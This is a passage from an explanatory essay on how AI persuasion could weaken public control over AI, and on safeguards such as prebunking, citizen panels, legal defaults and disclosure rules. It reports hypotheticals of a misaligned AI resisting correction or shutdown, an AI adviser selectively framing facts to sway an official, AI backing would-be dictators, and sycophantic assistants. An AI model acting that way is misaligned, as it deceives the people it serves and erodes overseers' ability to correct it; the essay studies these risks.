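| Highly skilled persuader | More trust than any other source, despite a warning that it may be lying | 15% |

She called these "very made-up numbers". Since then, the conditions she described have become more common. In Labow's survey, 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide how to vote. But most persuasion experiments have measured the effect of one conversation, so the influence of an AI companion over months or years remains a conjecture.

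Barnes also pointed out that a persuader does not need a permanent effect if people keep coming back before it wears off. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone ten points, 40% of the accumulated shift remains a month later, and the effects add up. The shift would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. The total would be smaller if later conversations mostly repeated arguments the person had already accepted.

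Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected AI tools for persuasion to improve gradually, along with defences against them, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true. He was particularly concerned that movements would use these tools to make their own members more committed. The world might then have fewer and stronger ideologies, and people would find it harder to notice and solve any difficult problem, including how to control AI. In this account, AI rules could suffer even if nobody campaigned against them. Kokotajlo labelled his post as speculation and gave a 5% chance that the problem would turn out to matter more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

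### Who would do the persuading?

Some AI companies and investors have already spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to influence the rules they will face, and their means of persuading people are growing. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI, which the AI could use to learn what persuades them. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, said it had raised more than $100 million by the end of 2025.

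In Barnes's pessimistic scenario for about 2031, companies fight unwelcome regulation by having their companion chatbots make users feel sorry for an AI that is supposedly afraid of being modified or shut down. She gave no example of a company doing this, but some users of the companion app Replika were already advising others to close the app when not using it, because their chatbot had told them that it suffered when left alone.

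A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could have its own reason to oppose any rule that let people correct it or switch it off. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026) suggests that such an AI might arise if a hostile government tampered with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty, or if a system came to seek power for itself. Rushing assumes that such a system exists to examine what it could achieve, so the essay is not evidence that one will exist.

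Persuasion may do harm even if no one plans it. Barnes warned that companies that train assistants on users' approval will reward the assistants for telling people what they want to hear. Such an assistant would make its users' mistakes harder to correct, even though it would not campaign against AI rules. She thought the danger from persuasion alone was about a tenth as large as the danger from misaligned AI. But the two dangers overlap, and she guessed that about a quarter of the scenarios in which misaligned AI leads to catastrophe would include society-wide persuasion.

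### Would people see the harm in time?

Data centres are easy to see, and Americans turned against them within months. Smokers usually fell ill decades after they started, which gave the tobacco companies much more time to persuade the public. AI could cause both kinds of harm. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He would know at once if that happened, but a gradual loss of control over how governments and companies make decisions would be much harder to notice.

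*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control as companies and governments hand over one task after another to AI. In this scenario, AI does the work better or more cheaply, and any company or government that refuses to use it falls behind its competitors. The economy may grow and public services may improve while people make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. This can happen without any AI planning it or anyone voting for it. Companies that profit from the change can also spend some of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion in its favour.

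Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the last moment when people could still reduce the risk, which may come long before AI visibly takes over. People could therefore change their minds too late. A serious accident with a less capable system might alarm them sooner, but nobody knows whether one would happen before that moment.

### Laws, pauses and treaties

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The Los Angeles Times reports that leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump opposed one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. AI companies are therefore not all trying to persuade people of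 the same thing, although those that ask for rules may also prefer rules that suit them.

To defeat a bill that would slow AI development, its opponents would have to persuade enough voters or legislators that it was premature, badly written or helpful to China. They would not have to convince anyone that people should give up control of AI. The persuasion would need to last only until the bill failed, although opponents might have to repeat it when supporters introduced another.

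Public opinion gives opponents of strict AI laws some room to persuade voters. A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so opponents could attack almost any strict bill by saying it would stop development. Opinion also differs by party. In Labow's survey, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and Republicans were more likely to prioritize competing with other countries. Trump's opposition to a slowdown gives his supporters a cue to reject one, though in September most Republicans still did not think the pace was right.

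Persuading people to give up control would be much harder than blocking a rule. The table compares what opponents of control would need in the United States. Its last two rows treat answers to general survey questions as votes on a specific proposal, so they show only the difference in scale.

| Aim | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Block an ordinary bill in the Senate | 41 of 100 senators |
| Block a treaty, or uphold a president's veto in the Senate | 34 of 100 senators |
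| Defeat a slowdown that starts with 64% support in a referendum | Just over 14% of voters switch sides |
| Win a referendum to give up control that 80% want to keep | Just over 30% of voters switch sides |

A loss of 14 points would not be unusual, since support for California's tobacco tax fell by about 17 points in 2012. It would be far more unusual for a campaign to turn 20% support into a majority, and the campaign would also have to keep that majority until people could no longer take control back. A campaign against a bill can succeed even while most people still support the bill's aim.

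Once a law limiting AI is in force, its supporters only have to block a repeal, which is easier than passing the law. A temporary pause protects them less, because they have to win again each time it comes up for renewal.

An international treaty is even more fragile. Suppose five countries agree to limit AI development, and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five are still members after ten years is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%. The treaty's real chance of lasting could be quite different, because it might survive one departure and countries' decisions would affect one another. But if the treaty needs all five members, a persuader only has to turn opinion against it in one of them.

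*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. The new House members include Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, whom NDTV Profit describes as the architects of sweeping AI laws in Colorado and California. Their arrival makes a federal bill more likely, but Trump could veto it. Opponents could then block the bill by holding only a third of the votes in one chamber, and they might do that without persuading the public of anything.

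### Officials with AI advisers

An AI adviser could influence the government's decisions without changing any votes. Rushing cites US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that the Pentagon would soon have the world's leading AI models on all its networks, and says that many legislative staff use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. These examples are evidence that officials rely on AI, but not that an AI has deceived them.

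Rushing imagines a politician whose AI adviser tries to convince her that a long-serving human adviser is secretly undermining her. The AI has been right about many surprising things. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. She therefore has good reason to take its evidence against her colleague seriously. People are on their guard against a salesman, but this politician usually does better by trusting the AI. It might not have to lie, since it could emphasise some facts and leave out others.

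An AI would need to persuade only one minister, or a majority of a regulator's board, of a single claim, for instance about a colleague or a test result. They would have to believe it only until they had made a decision that is hard to reverse. Persuasion fades over weeks and months, which limits campaigns aimed at voters but would hardly matter here. Rushing claims that future systems that outperform people at every remote job could get most people to do something slightly outside what they would normally consider, not that they could persuade people of anything at all.

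Part of this reasoning applies to any adviser, human or AI. If the politician later learns that her adviser's answers were right, she has evidence that the adviser is competent, but weaker evidence that it is honest on questions whose answers she never learns. Governments have long dealt with this problem by consulting several advisers with different loyalties and requiring written reasons. That protection would fail if the politician, her staff and the experts she consulted all relied on the same AI, because she would learn very little from their agreement.

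*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a short essay, argues that an AI would not need to win over the public if it could help ambitious individuals gain power, as Lenin and Hitler did without an AI's help. It suggests the leaders of AI companies as early targets for persuasion, because they already expect AI to turn out well and may be biased towards something they helped to make.

Most people with dictatorial ambitions fail, but the essay argues that an AI could back many of them at once. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success among 100 would be 63%. But this assumes that nobody discovers the scheme. If each attempt were twice as likely to expose the whole scheme as to succeed, the chance of success before exposure would never exceed one in three, however many people the AI backed. These probabilities are invented, and any confidence that the scheme would work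 is unfounded.

The essay's best evidence that AI can already influence people strongly is that some chatbot users have developed delusions and damaged their own lives. But the essay concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. Their cases do not show that a chatbot could lead the head of a company or a government to a particular decision.

One reader of the essay asked what an AI that still needed people to run the world would do with its influence. Another replied that it would convince people it was safe and speed up the building of robots that could replace them. If so, even an AI that wanted full control would first need people to relax a precaution, not to surrender. Both readers were speculating.

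### The public as a last check on a seizure of power

Soldiers can resist a takeover by refusing to fire on a crowd, civil servants by refusing to carry out orders, and everyone else by striking or protesting. A group that tried to seize power would need enough people to believe that the takeover was lawful or that nobody else would resist it, but it would not need most of the public to approve. In a sudden coup, people might have to believe this for only a few days.

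A small change in what people expect of one another can decide whether they resist. In a 1978 example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99, so all 100 riot. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first person riots. A rumour could likewise stop a protest against a coup by making a few people more hesitant, even if everyone still opposed the coup. But an equally small change in the other direction could start a protest, so a persuader could not count on the result.

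Until now, seizing power has required the help of thousands of people, any of whom could refuse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, said in an interview with Qureshi that AI could remove this limit by doing their work for a small group. Persuading people to cooperate would then matter less, because the group could manage without them.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to ordinary government. States have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to look after them. They compare a state that relied on AI to countries that live off oil revenue, where citizens have less influence because the government depends less on their taxes. The comparison gives the idea some support, but oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways. It is also uncertain whether AI will ever replace most human workers. Hadshar said in a December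 2025 interview that she would not be very concerned about an extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time.

In the future Hadshar describes, Americans keep the right to vote, but small groups within the parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates who approve of what the big technology companies are doing. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous state payments wins. A few people decide foreign policy and investment. Persuading voters to accept this would take years of influence over their news and values, but they might not object much while they were growing richer.

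She also thinks that journalists and judges may be more important checks on power than the public as a whole, so it matters where they get their information. Most people, including many who are now rich or influential, would lose from an extreme concentration of power, so strong opposition is likely. Opponents might still fail to act together if events moved too fast, if a war or mass unemployment distracted them, or if they could not tell a permanent shift in power from ordinary corruption.

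Citizens would lose this leverage only after AI had replaced much of their work. Until then, they could strike, withhold taxes and demand laws to protect their influence. A campaign that merely delayed those laws for ten years might therefore do more to weaken the public's ability to act as a last check than any propaganda during the seizure of power.

### Objections

Kokotajlo's *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* began as a reply to a friend who argued that societies, unlike hacked computers, adapt because people notice new ways of gaining power and push back. History partly supports the friend, since people have learned to distrust many kinds of advertising and fraud. Kokotajlo replies that AI tools could learn from millions of conversations faster than people learn to recognise the tools. Kulveit and colleagues similarly note that societies took decades to understand the risks of spam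 and social media. Neither argument shows that adaptation would fail, and Kokotajlo expected defences to limit the damage.

Rival AI systems might expose each other's lies. But according to Rushing, a rival would have to want to expose the lie and be able to discover it, and several AIs might instead work together. Even if one did accuse another, a busy politician might dismiss the dispute as the result of an ordinary mistake. These objections are plausible, but rivals could still help, because a politician who sees two advisers disagree has at least a reason to look at the evidence before she acts. It is unclear whether she would reach the right answer, since competing persuaders do not always bring out the truth.

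People also resist beliefs that would leave them worse off, which is part of Mercier's case that people are not gullible. Rushing replies that an AI can present a false claim as being in the listener's interest, and that people usually benefit from trusting a useful adviser. Mercier's argument is strongest when the belief has personal consequences. The truck driver in Minnesota would be hard to convince that self-driving trucks are good for him, and a soldier would want to be very sure before firing on a crowd. The argument is much weaker for a voter who has to judge a technical rule on AI testing.

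### When leaders ignore the public

Persuasion may also be unnecessary, because governments often fail to do what most people want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared survey answers from 1981 to 2002 on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the US government did within four years. Taken alone, the views of Americans with average incomes predicted policy reasonably well. Once they also accounted for what affluent Americans and the main interest groups wanted, the views of average citizens had almost no effect of their own. Even proposals with about 80% public support became policy only about 43% of the time.

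Critics think Gilens and Page's study understates the influence of average citizens. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the study's proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got the result they wanted 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the study's statistical method cannot reliably separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are so similar. Gilens and Page replied that average citizens may often get what they want only because richer people want it too.

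If Gilens and Page are right, campaigns to change the average citizen's opinion of AI would make little difference, and the argument about mass persuasion would fail because public opinion did not control policy to begin with. That would not reassure the argument's supporters. On the critics' reading, voters have a better chance of obtaining control of AI, so others have more reason to mislead them. Both sides use the same data, in which even very popular policy changes fail more often than they succeed.

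Voters who want strict AI rules may also have nobody to vote for. In Labow's survey, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. Politicians respond when enough voters care strongly about an issue, as some did over data centres in 2026. People who want to stop rules for AI developers may therefore gain more by keeping voters' attention on other subjects than by trying to change their opinion of AI.

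## Which safeguards make public control harder to capture?

A safeguard can protect a vote even if it only weakens persuasion. Suppose 64% of voters support a referendum measure to slow AI development, and the campaign against it could turn 20% of all voters from supporters into opponents. A safeguard that halved the campaign's effect would leave support at 54% instead of 44%, so the measure would still pass. But someone has to run the safeguard, and a company or government that gained control of it could use it to mislead those voters or to keep a bad rule in force.

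### Hearing the other side

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how opposing arguments affect opinion in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). Participants read arguments for and against a plan to limit urban growth, or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often participants read it. Competing arguments changed each other's influence but did not eliminate it. This is encouraging for a group with a good case and little money, provided voters hear the case.

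Voters also have to hear opposing messages at the right time. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were the exception. A company that can afford to advertise until polling day therefore has an advantage over opponents who run out of money earlier.

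Free airtime or an official voters' guide can correct part of this imbalance, as the anti-smoking messages on American television apparently did. The weak point is whoever decides which groups may reply. Tobacco companies had earlier used the broadcasting rule behind those messages, and a company could set up a feeble opponent to take the place of a serious one.

### Warnings before the message

"Prebunking" warns people before they hear a misleading claim, whereas a reply usually comes afterward. It usually includes a weakened example with a rebuttal. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes warnings about a particular false claim from warnings about a technique, such as a false choice between two options. Warnings about techniques are more useful when nobody knows what the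 next claim will be.

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos about manipulation techniques. In survey experiments, people who watched one recognised its technique better than people who watched a neutral video, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. This means the average viewer did better than 61% to 75% of the comparison group. The videos had a smaller effect, of 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations, on which posts people trusted or said they would share.

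The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked viewers one question within 24 hours. The effect was 0.09, just under the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest worth having. If half the viewers would have answered correctly without the videos, an effect of 0.09 means four or five more correct answers per hundred viewers.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast protection against misinformation fades. The table shows the difference from a comparison group in standard deviations.

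| Form of warning | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a false claim on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Online game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | | 0.23 |

The figures for video are in doubt, because Maertens and colleagues write that its effect lost significance within two weeks unless people got a reminder. Memory explained more of the lasting protection than motivation did. People who saw a second video reviewing the technique were still 0.44 ahead after 29 days. Prebunking meant to counter advertising before a referendum would therefore probably need repeating.

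People also recognise a technique more easily when a researcher asks about it than when they are scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested the emotional-language video on people browsing a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts relevant to that one technique. Adding real posts, or invented ones that used other techniques, removed the effect. However, *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) found that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation in a British simulation with 2,430 people, so it is still unclear whether inoculation works while people are scrolling.

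In a trial on Twitter, reported in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted users with a video and found no meaningful change in what they posted or shared. The trial was inconclusive because only about 7.5% of those users saw the video.

Warnings about AI have worked better so far, at least when people read them immediately before a conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. A chatbot then argued against each participant's view on housing or one of 15 other political questions. Across 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the chatbot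 would take had no measurable additional effect.

An effect of that size would preserve the slowdown in the opening example. However, the study has not been peer reviewed, and the warning reduced the shift in people's views by only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had not moved people very far to begin with. Nobody has tested whether the warning still works a week later. Campaigns have no reason to show it, so a law or the chatbot's supplier would have to require it.

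The study also does not show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad. They may simply have changed their minds less. A warning of that kind protects false beliefs as well as true ones, and a company could use one against its critics by telling customers to expect scare stories about its product. A warning that discloses how a chatbot was instructed is harder to misuse than one that identifies whom to distrust.

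### Citizens chosen by lot

Downs's voter stays ignorant because her vote will not decide anything. A person the government picks at random for a panel of a few hundred has more influence and is given time to study. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method called the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, and let them question rival experts and discuss the issue in small groups. The researchers then survey the same people again.

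South Korea used one in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign to stop them, but construction was well under way. A public committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and chose 500 of those willing to take part, matching the public by age, sex and opinion. In the end, 471 completed the process. They studied written materials and online lectures for about a month and then met for three days in October. The committee's surveys gave these results:

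| Stage | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| After study materials and presentations | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| After the three-day meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

When the committee finally asked the panel to choose, 59.5% said to resume construction. Moon accepted the result and work restarted. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, and Moon kept that policy.

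Nearly all of the rise from 37% to 57% came from undecided people, who split much as the others already had. Some individuals switched sides, but the switches nearly cancelled out. The rise therefore makes the change look larger than it was, and the poll is poor evidence that deliberation overturns public opinion. It is better evidence that a panel can resist the government that set it up, since this one rejected what the president had campaigned on.

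Replacing the citizens on a panel with AI would save time and money, but it could change the decision. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated the Korean case with language models that played real survey respondents. After debating, between 31% and 49% of the simulated citizens who chose a side wanted to resume construction, compared with 59% of the real ones, so a government that relied on the simulation would have cancelled the reactors.

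Talking to a chatbot may have some of the same effect on people as deliberating does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models were not instructed to persuade. The 65 proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with roughly 400 to 960 participants, so the researchers could compare how average opinion on each proposal changed in the two settings. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations too. This pattern did not appear among people who chatted about travel instead.

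The six models had very similar effects, even though users rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. After the conversations, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was practically unchanged, whereas in the deliberative polls it had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers suggest that chatbots may agree with their users too readily, which a stranger from the other party would not do.

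This is reassuring about ordinary use of the models at the time, but we can infer little from it about a model instructed to take a side. Even where opinions moved in the same direction, people may have changed their minds for different reasons. Half of the 12 topics also concerned chatbots themselves, an issue in which the models' makers have a stake. The benchmark is most useful as a warning. If conversations with chatbots began to shift opinion on AI rules in the developer's favour, and deliberating citizens had not moved that way, someone should investigate.

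People who want to control a panel can choose its question, experts and briefing materials instead of persuading its members one by one. Letting both sides approve the materials helps, though it also lets either side stall. A panel also has to convince people who were not on it. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system in 2004. The following year, 57.7% of voters backed it, but the government required 60%. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% backed it.

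### Who has to win the vote

Blocking a proposal is usually easier than passing one, so it matters a great deal what happens by law if nobody wins. Until 1962, a company in the United States could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed thalidomide, had to keep finding grounds to ask for more data while the manufacturer pressed her to let it through. The drug was found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress then reversed the default, so that a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it and a manufacturer can no longer get it sold merely by creating doubt.

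The country's 1976 law on industrial chemicals instead left some 62,000 substances on sale and required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a substance posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, a court threw out most of the ban in 1991, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. Requiring a regulator's approval before the most powerful AI systems reach the market would resemble the drug law, while a power to recall them after harm would resemble the chemicals law, because a company could keep selling its system unless the regulator acted.

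An expiry date on a restriction weakens it, because its supporters have to win again at each renewal. Putting the expiry date on the permission is safer, but the protection also depends on what happens when a renewal vote is deadlocked. The European Union puts expiry dates on its pesticide approvals. Its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to run out in December 2023, and the member states twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewing it. Under the EU's rules, the decision then passed to the European Commission, which renewed the approval for ten years.

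Delay works against persuasion because most persuasion fades. In Nevada, a citizens' initiative to change the state constitution must pass at two general elections in a row. In 2022, 53% of voters approved an initiative to introduce open primaries and ranked-choice voting. Two years later, after a stronger opposition campaign, 53% rejected it. The first result may have reflected temporary enthusiasm and the second a considered view, or the opponents may have misled people. The rule makes voters reconsider an initiative they have approved, but it doesn't ensure that they judge it well the second time.

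Alonso and Câmara's model also gives a reason to favour supermajorities, because a persuader must offer better evidence to win one. But industries have also used supermajority rules to protect their own victories. The app companies' Proposition 22 allowed California's legislature to amend it only by a seven-eighths vote, which made it almost impossible for later legislators to change.

The drawback of all these safeguards is that they protect whichever rule is already in force, good or bad. If lifting a restriction requires a two-thirds vote, just over a third of voters can keep a useless one indefinitely. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and some of the missing drugs would have helped people. Voters are unlikely to correct this kind of mistake, because they don't see the patients who died because no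 company developed the drug they needed.

A sensible compromise is to make safeguards harder to override when a mistake can't be undone. If people wrongly delay an AI system by a year, they can release it the year after, but if they wrongly release one that they can't recall, they may not get a second vote. Under this compromise, a few irreversible steps would have a strong default against them, and ordinary majorities would decide the rest.

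An independent regulator takes technical decisions away from voters whom a campaign might mislead, and appointed members with long terms need not worry about the next election. But a company then needs to persuade only a handful of people, as in the Los Angeles air-quality case. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit, partly because they care about it far more than the public does. Requiring regulators to publish their reasons, limiting their moves to jobs in the industry, and letting courts review their decisions all make capture harder, though a court can also weaken a regulator, as the asbestos case shows.

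### Who is speaking, and who paid

Voters can choose quite well without studying an issue if they know which interests support each side. In November 1988, Californians faced five rival ballot measures on car insurance. Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) reports an exit poll in which voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters. Those who knew little about the measures and didn't know the industry's position voted differently. In a later survey experiment, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) found that people may discount a group's advertisement once they learn about the financial interests behind it.

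Voters can easily use a sponsor's identity to judge a message, and that judgment is hard to argue with, so sponsors try to hide who they are. They give through a nonprofit that does not name its donors, or through a committee with a friendly name. California requires many ballot-measure advertisements to name their largest funders, but such a rule works only if it traces the money to its original source. Disclosure may also expose small donors to unpopular causes to harassment, which is a good reason to exempt small gifts but not large ones.

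Disclosure may work less well in a chatbot than on a leaflet. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product after an AI assistant promoted it, even though the researchers had told them that some products would be promoted and had labelled those products "Sponsored". When an assistant merely listed sponsored products first, 26.8% chose one. The label reduced the assistant's effect only slightly. This result does not contradict Orchinik and Rand's, because people may care less about being steered towards a product than towards a vote. But it suggests that a small label beside a fluent argument will have little effect.

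Labels that only identify an account as AI may also lead readers to trust unlabelled accounts more than they should. Since 2019, California has prohibited undisclosed bots that try to influence votes, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Honest operators comply with these rules, while operators of covert networks leave their accounts unlabelled.

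Proof of personhood certifies that users are human. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe how it could work. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, and gives her one digital credential. When she joins a website, cryptography lets her prove that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and gives her a different pseudonym on each site. The site can then limit her to one account, but neither the site nor the issuer can track her across websites.

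Requiring commenters to hold a credential proving they are real people would make fake crowds expensive. The broadband industry's campaign paid about 50 cents for each false comment to the FCC. If it had needed to rent a credential for $5 each time, 8.5 million comments would have cost over $42 million. But 20,000 emails to a regional regulator would still cost only $100,000, which is affordable for a company with a large stake. A credential also cannot show that its holder wrote, or even read, the letter she sent. The issuer would be an obvious target for capture, since it could invent people or refuse to enrol real ones. World, one of the best-known schemes, scans people's irises and was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Having several competing issuers reduces the danger of capture, but lets people collect several credentials.

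### Europe's rules and the platforms' answer

The EU has gone furthest in writing such safeguards into law. Since October 2025, its regulation on political advertising has required every paid political message to carry a label showing the sponsor, the amount paid and the vote or law it concerns. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people have provided and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as religion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not run political ads in the three months before an election or referendum.

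Google and Meta responded by ending sales of political advertising in the EU, so a rule meant to show who was paying has left fewer advertisements to inspect. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Its ban also covers "social issues", so a charity cannot pay it to carry a warning about a chemical or an AI system. The withdrawal probably changed voters' opinions very little, judging by the American experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook. But small groups lost a cheap way of replying, while politicians with millions of followers kept theirs. Sponsors can also still pay influencers secretly.

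The AI Act also bans some manipulation. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably not cover a chatbot that recites true but one-sided facts about a referendum. Even if the chatbot lied, enforcing the ban would require proof of significant harm, and one misled vote does the voter almost none. The Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight that suit political persuasion better than the ban does.

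### What AI developers have promised

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to measure before releasing a model, and the company later rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list, which the new version limited to capabilities that could cause severe and sudden or irreversible harm, such as thousands of deaths. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

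This makes some sense, because persuasion works slowly and a company can withdraw a manipulative chatbot. But a usage ban depends on catching the user, and it does not apply to the company's own influence. A slow change in opinion can also have a sudden result if it decides a vote.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its October 2024 policy but said that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to make a commitment. All three companies were assessing their own products.

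The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers less choice about which risks to assess. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its description covers manipulation of both large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, so OpenAI has agreed to assess in Europe a risk that it had dropped from its own list three months earlier. Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, so a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets them another way.

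These commitments target severe, deliberate manipulation. A popular assistant that leaned slightly against a bill to regulate its maker would fall below all the thresholds, but could still affect a vote as close as Oregon's on food labels. If companies gave them access, outside researchers could look for such a lean by asking rival assistants the same questions. They would miss a lean that all the assistants shared, and the six models in the deliberation experiment influenced people in much the same way.
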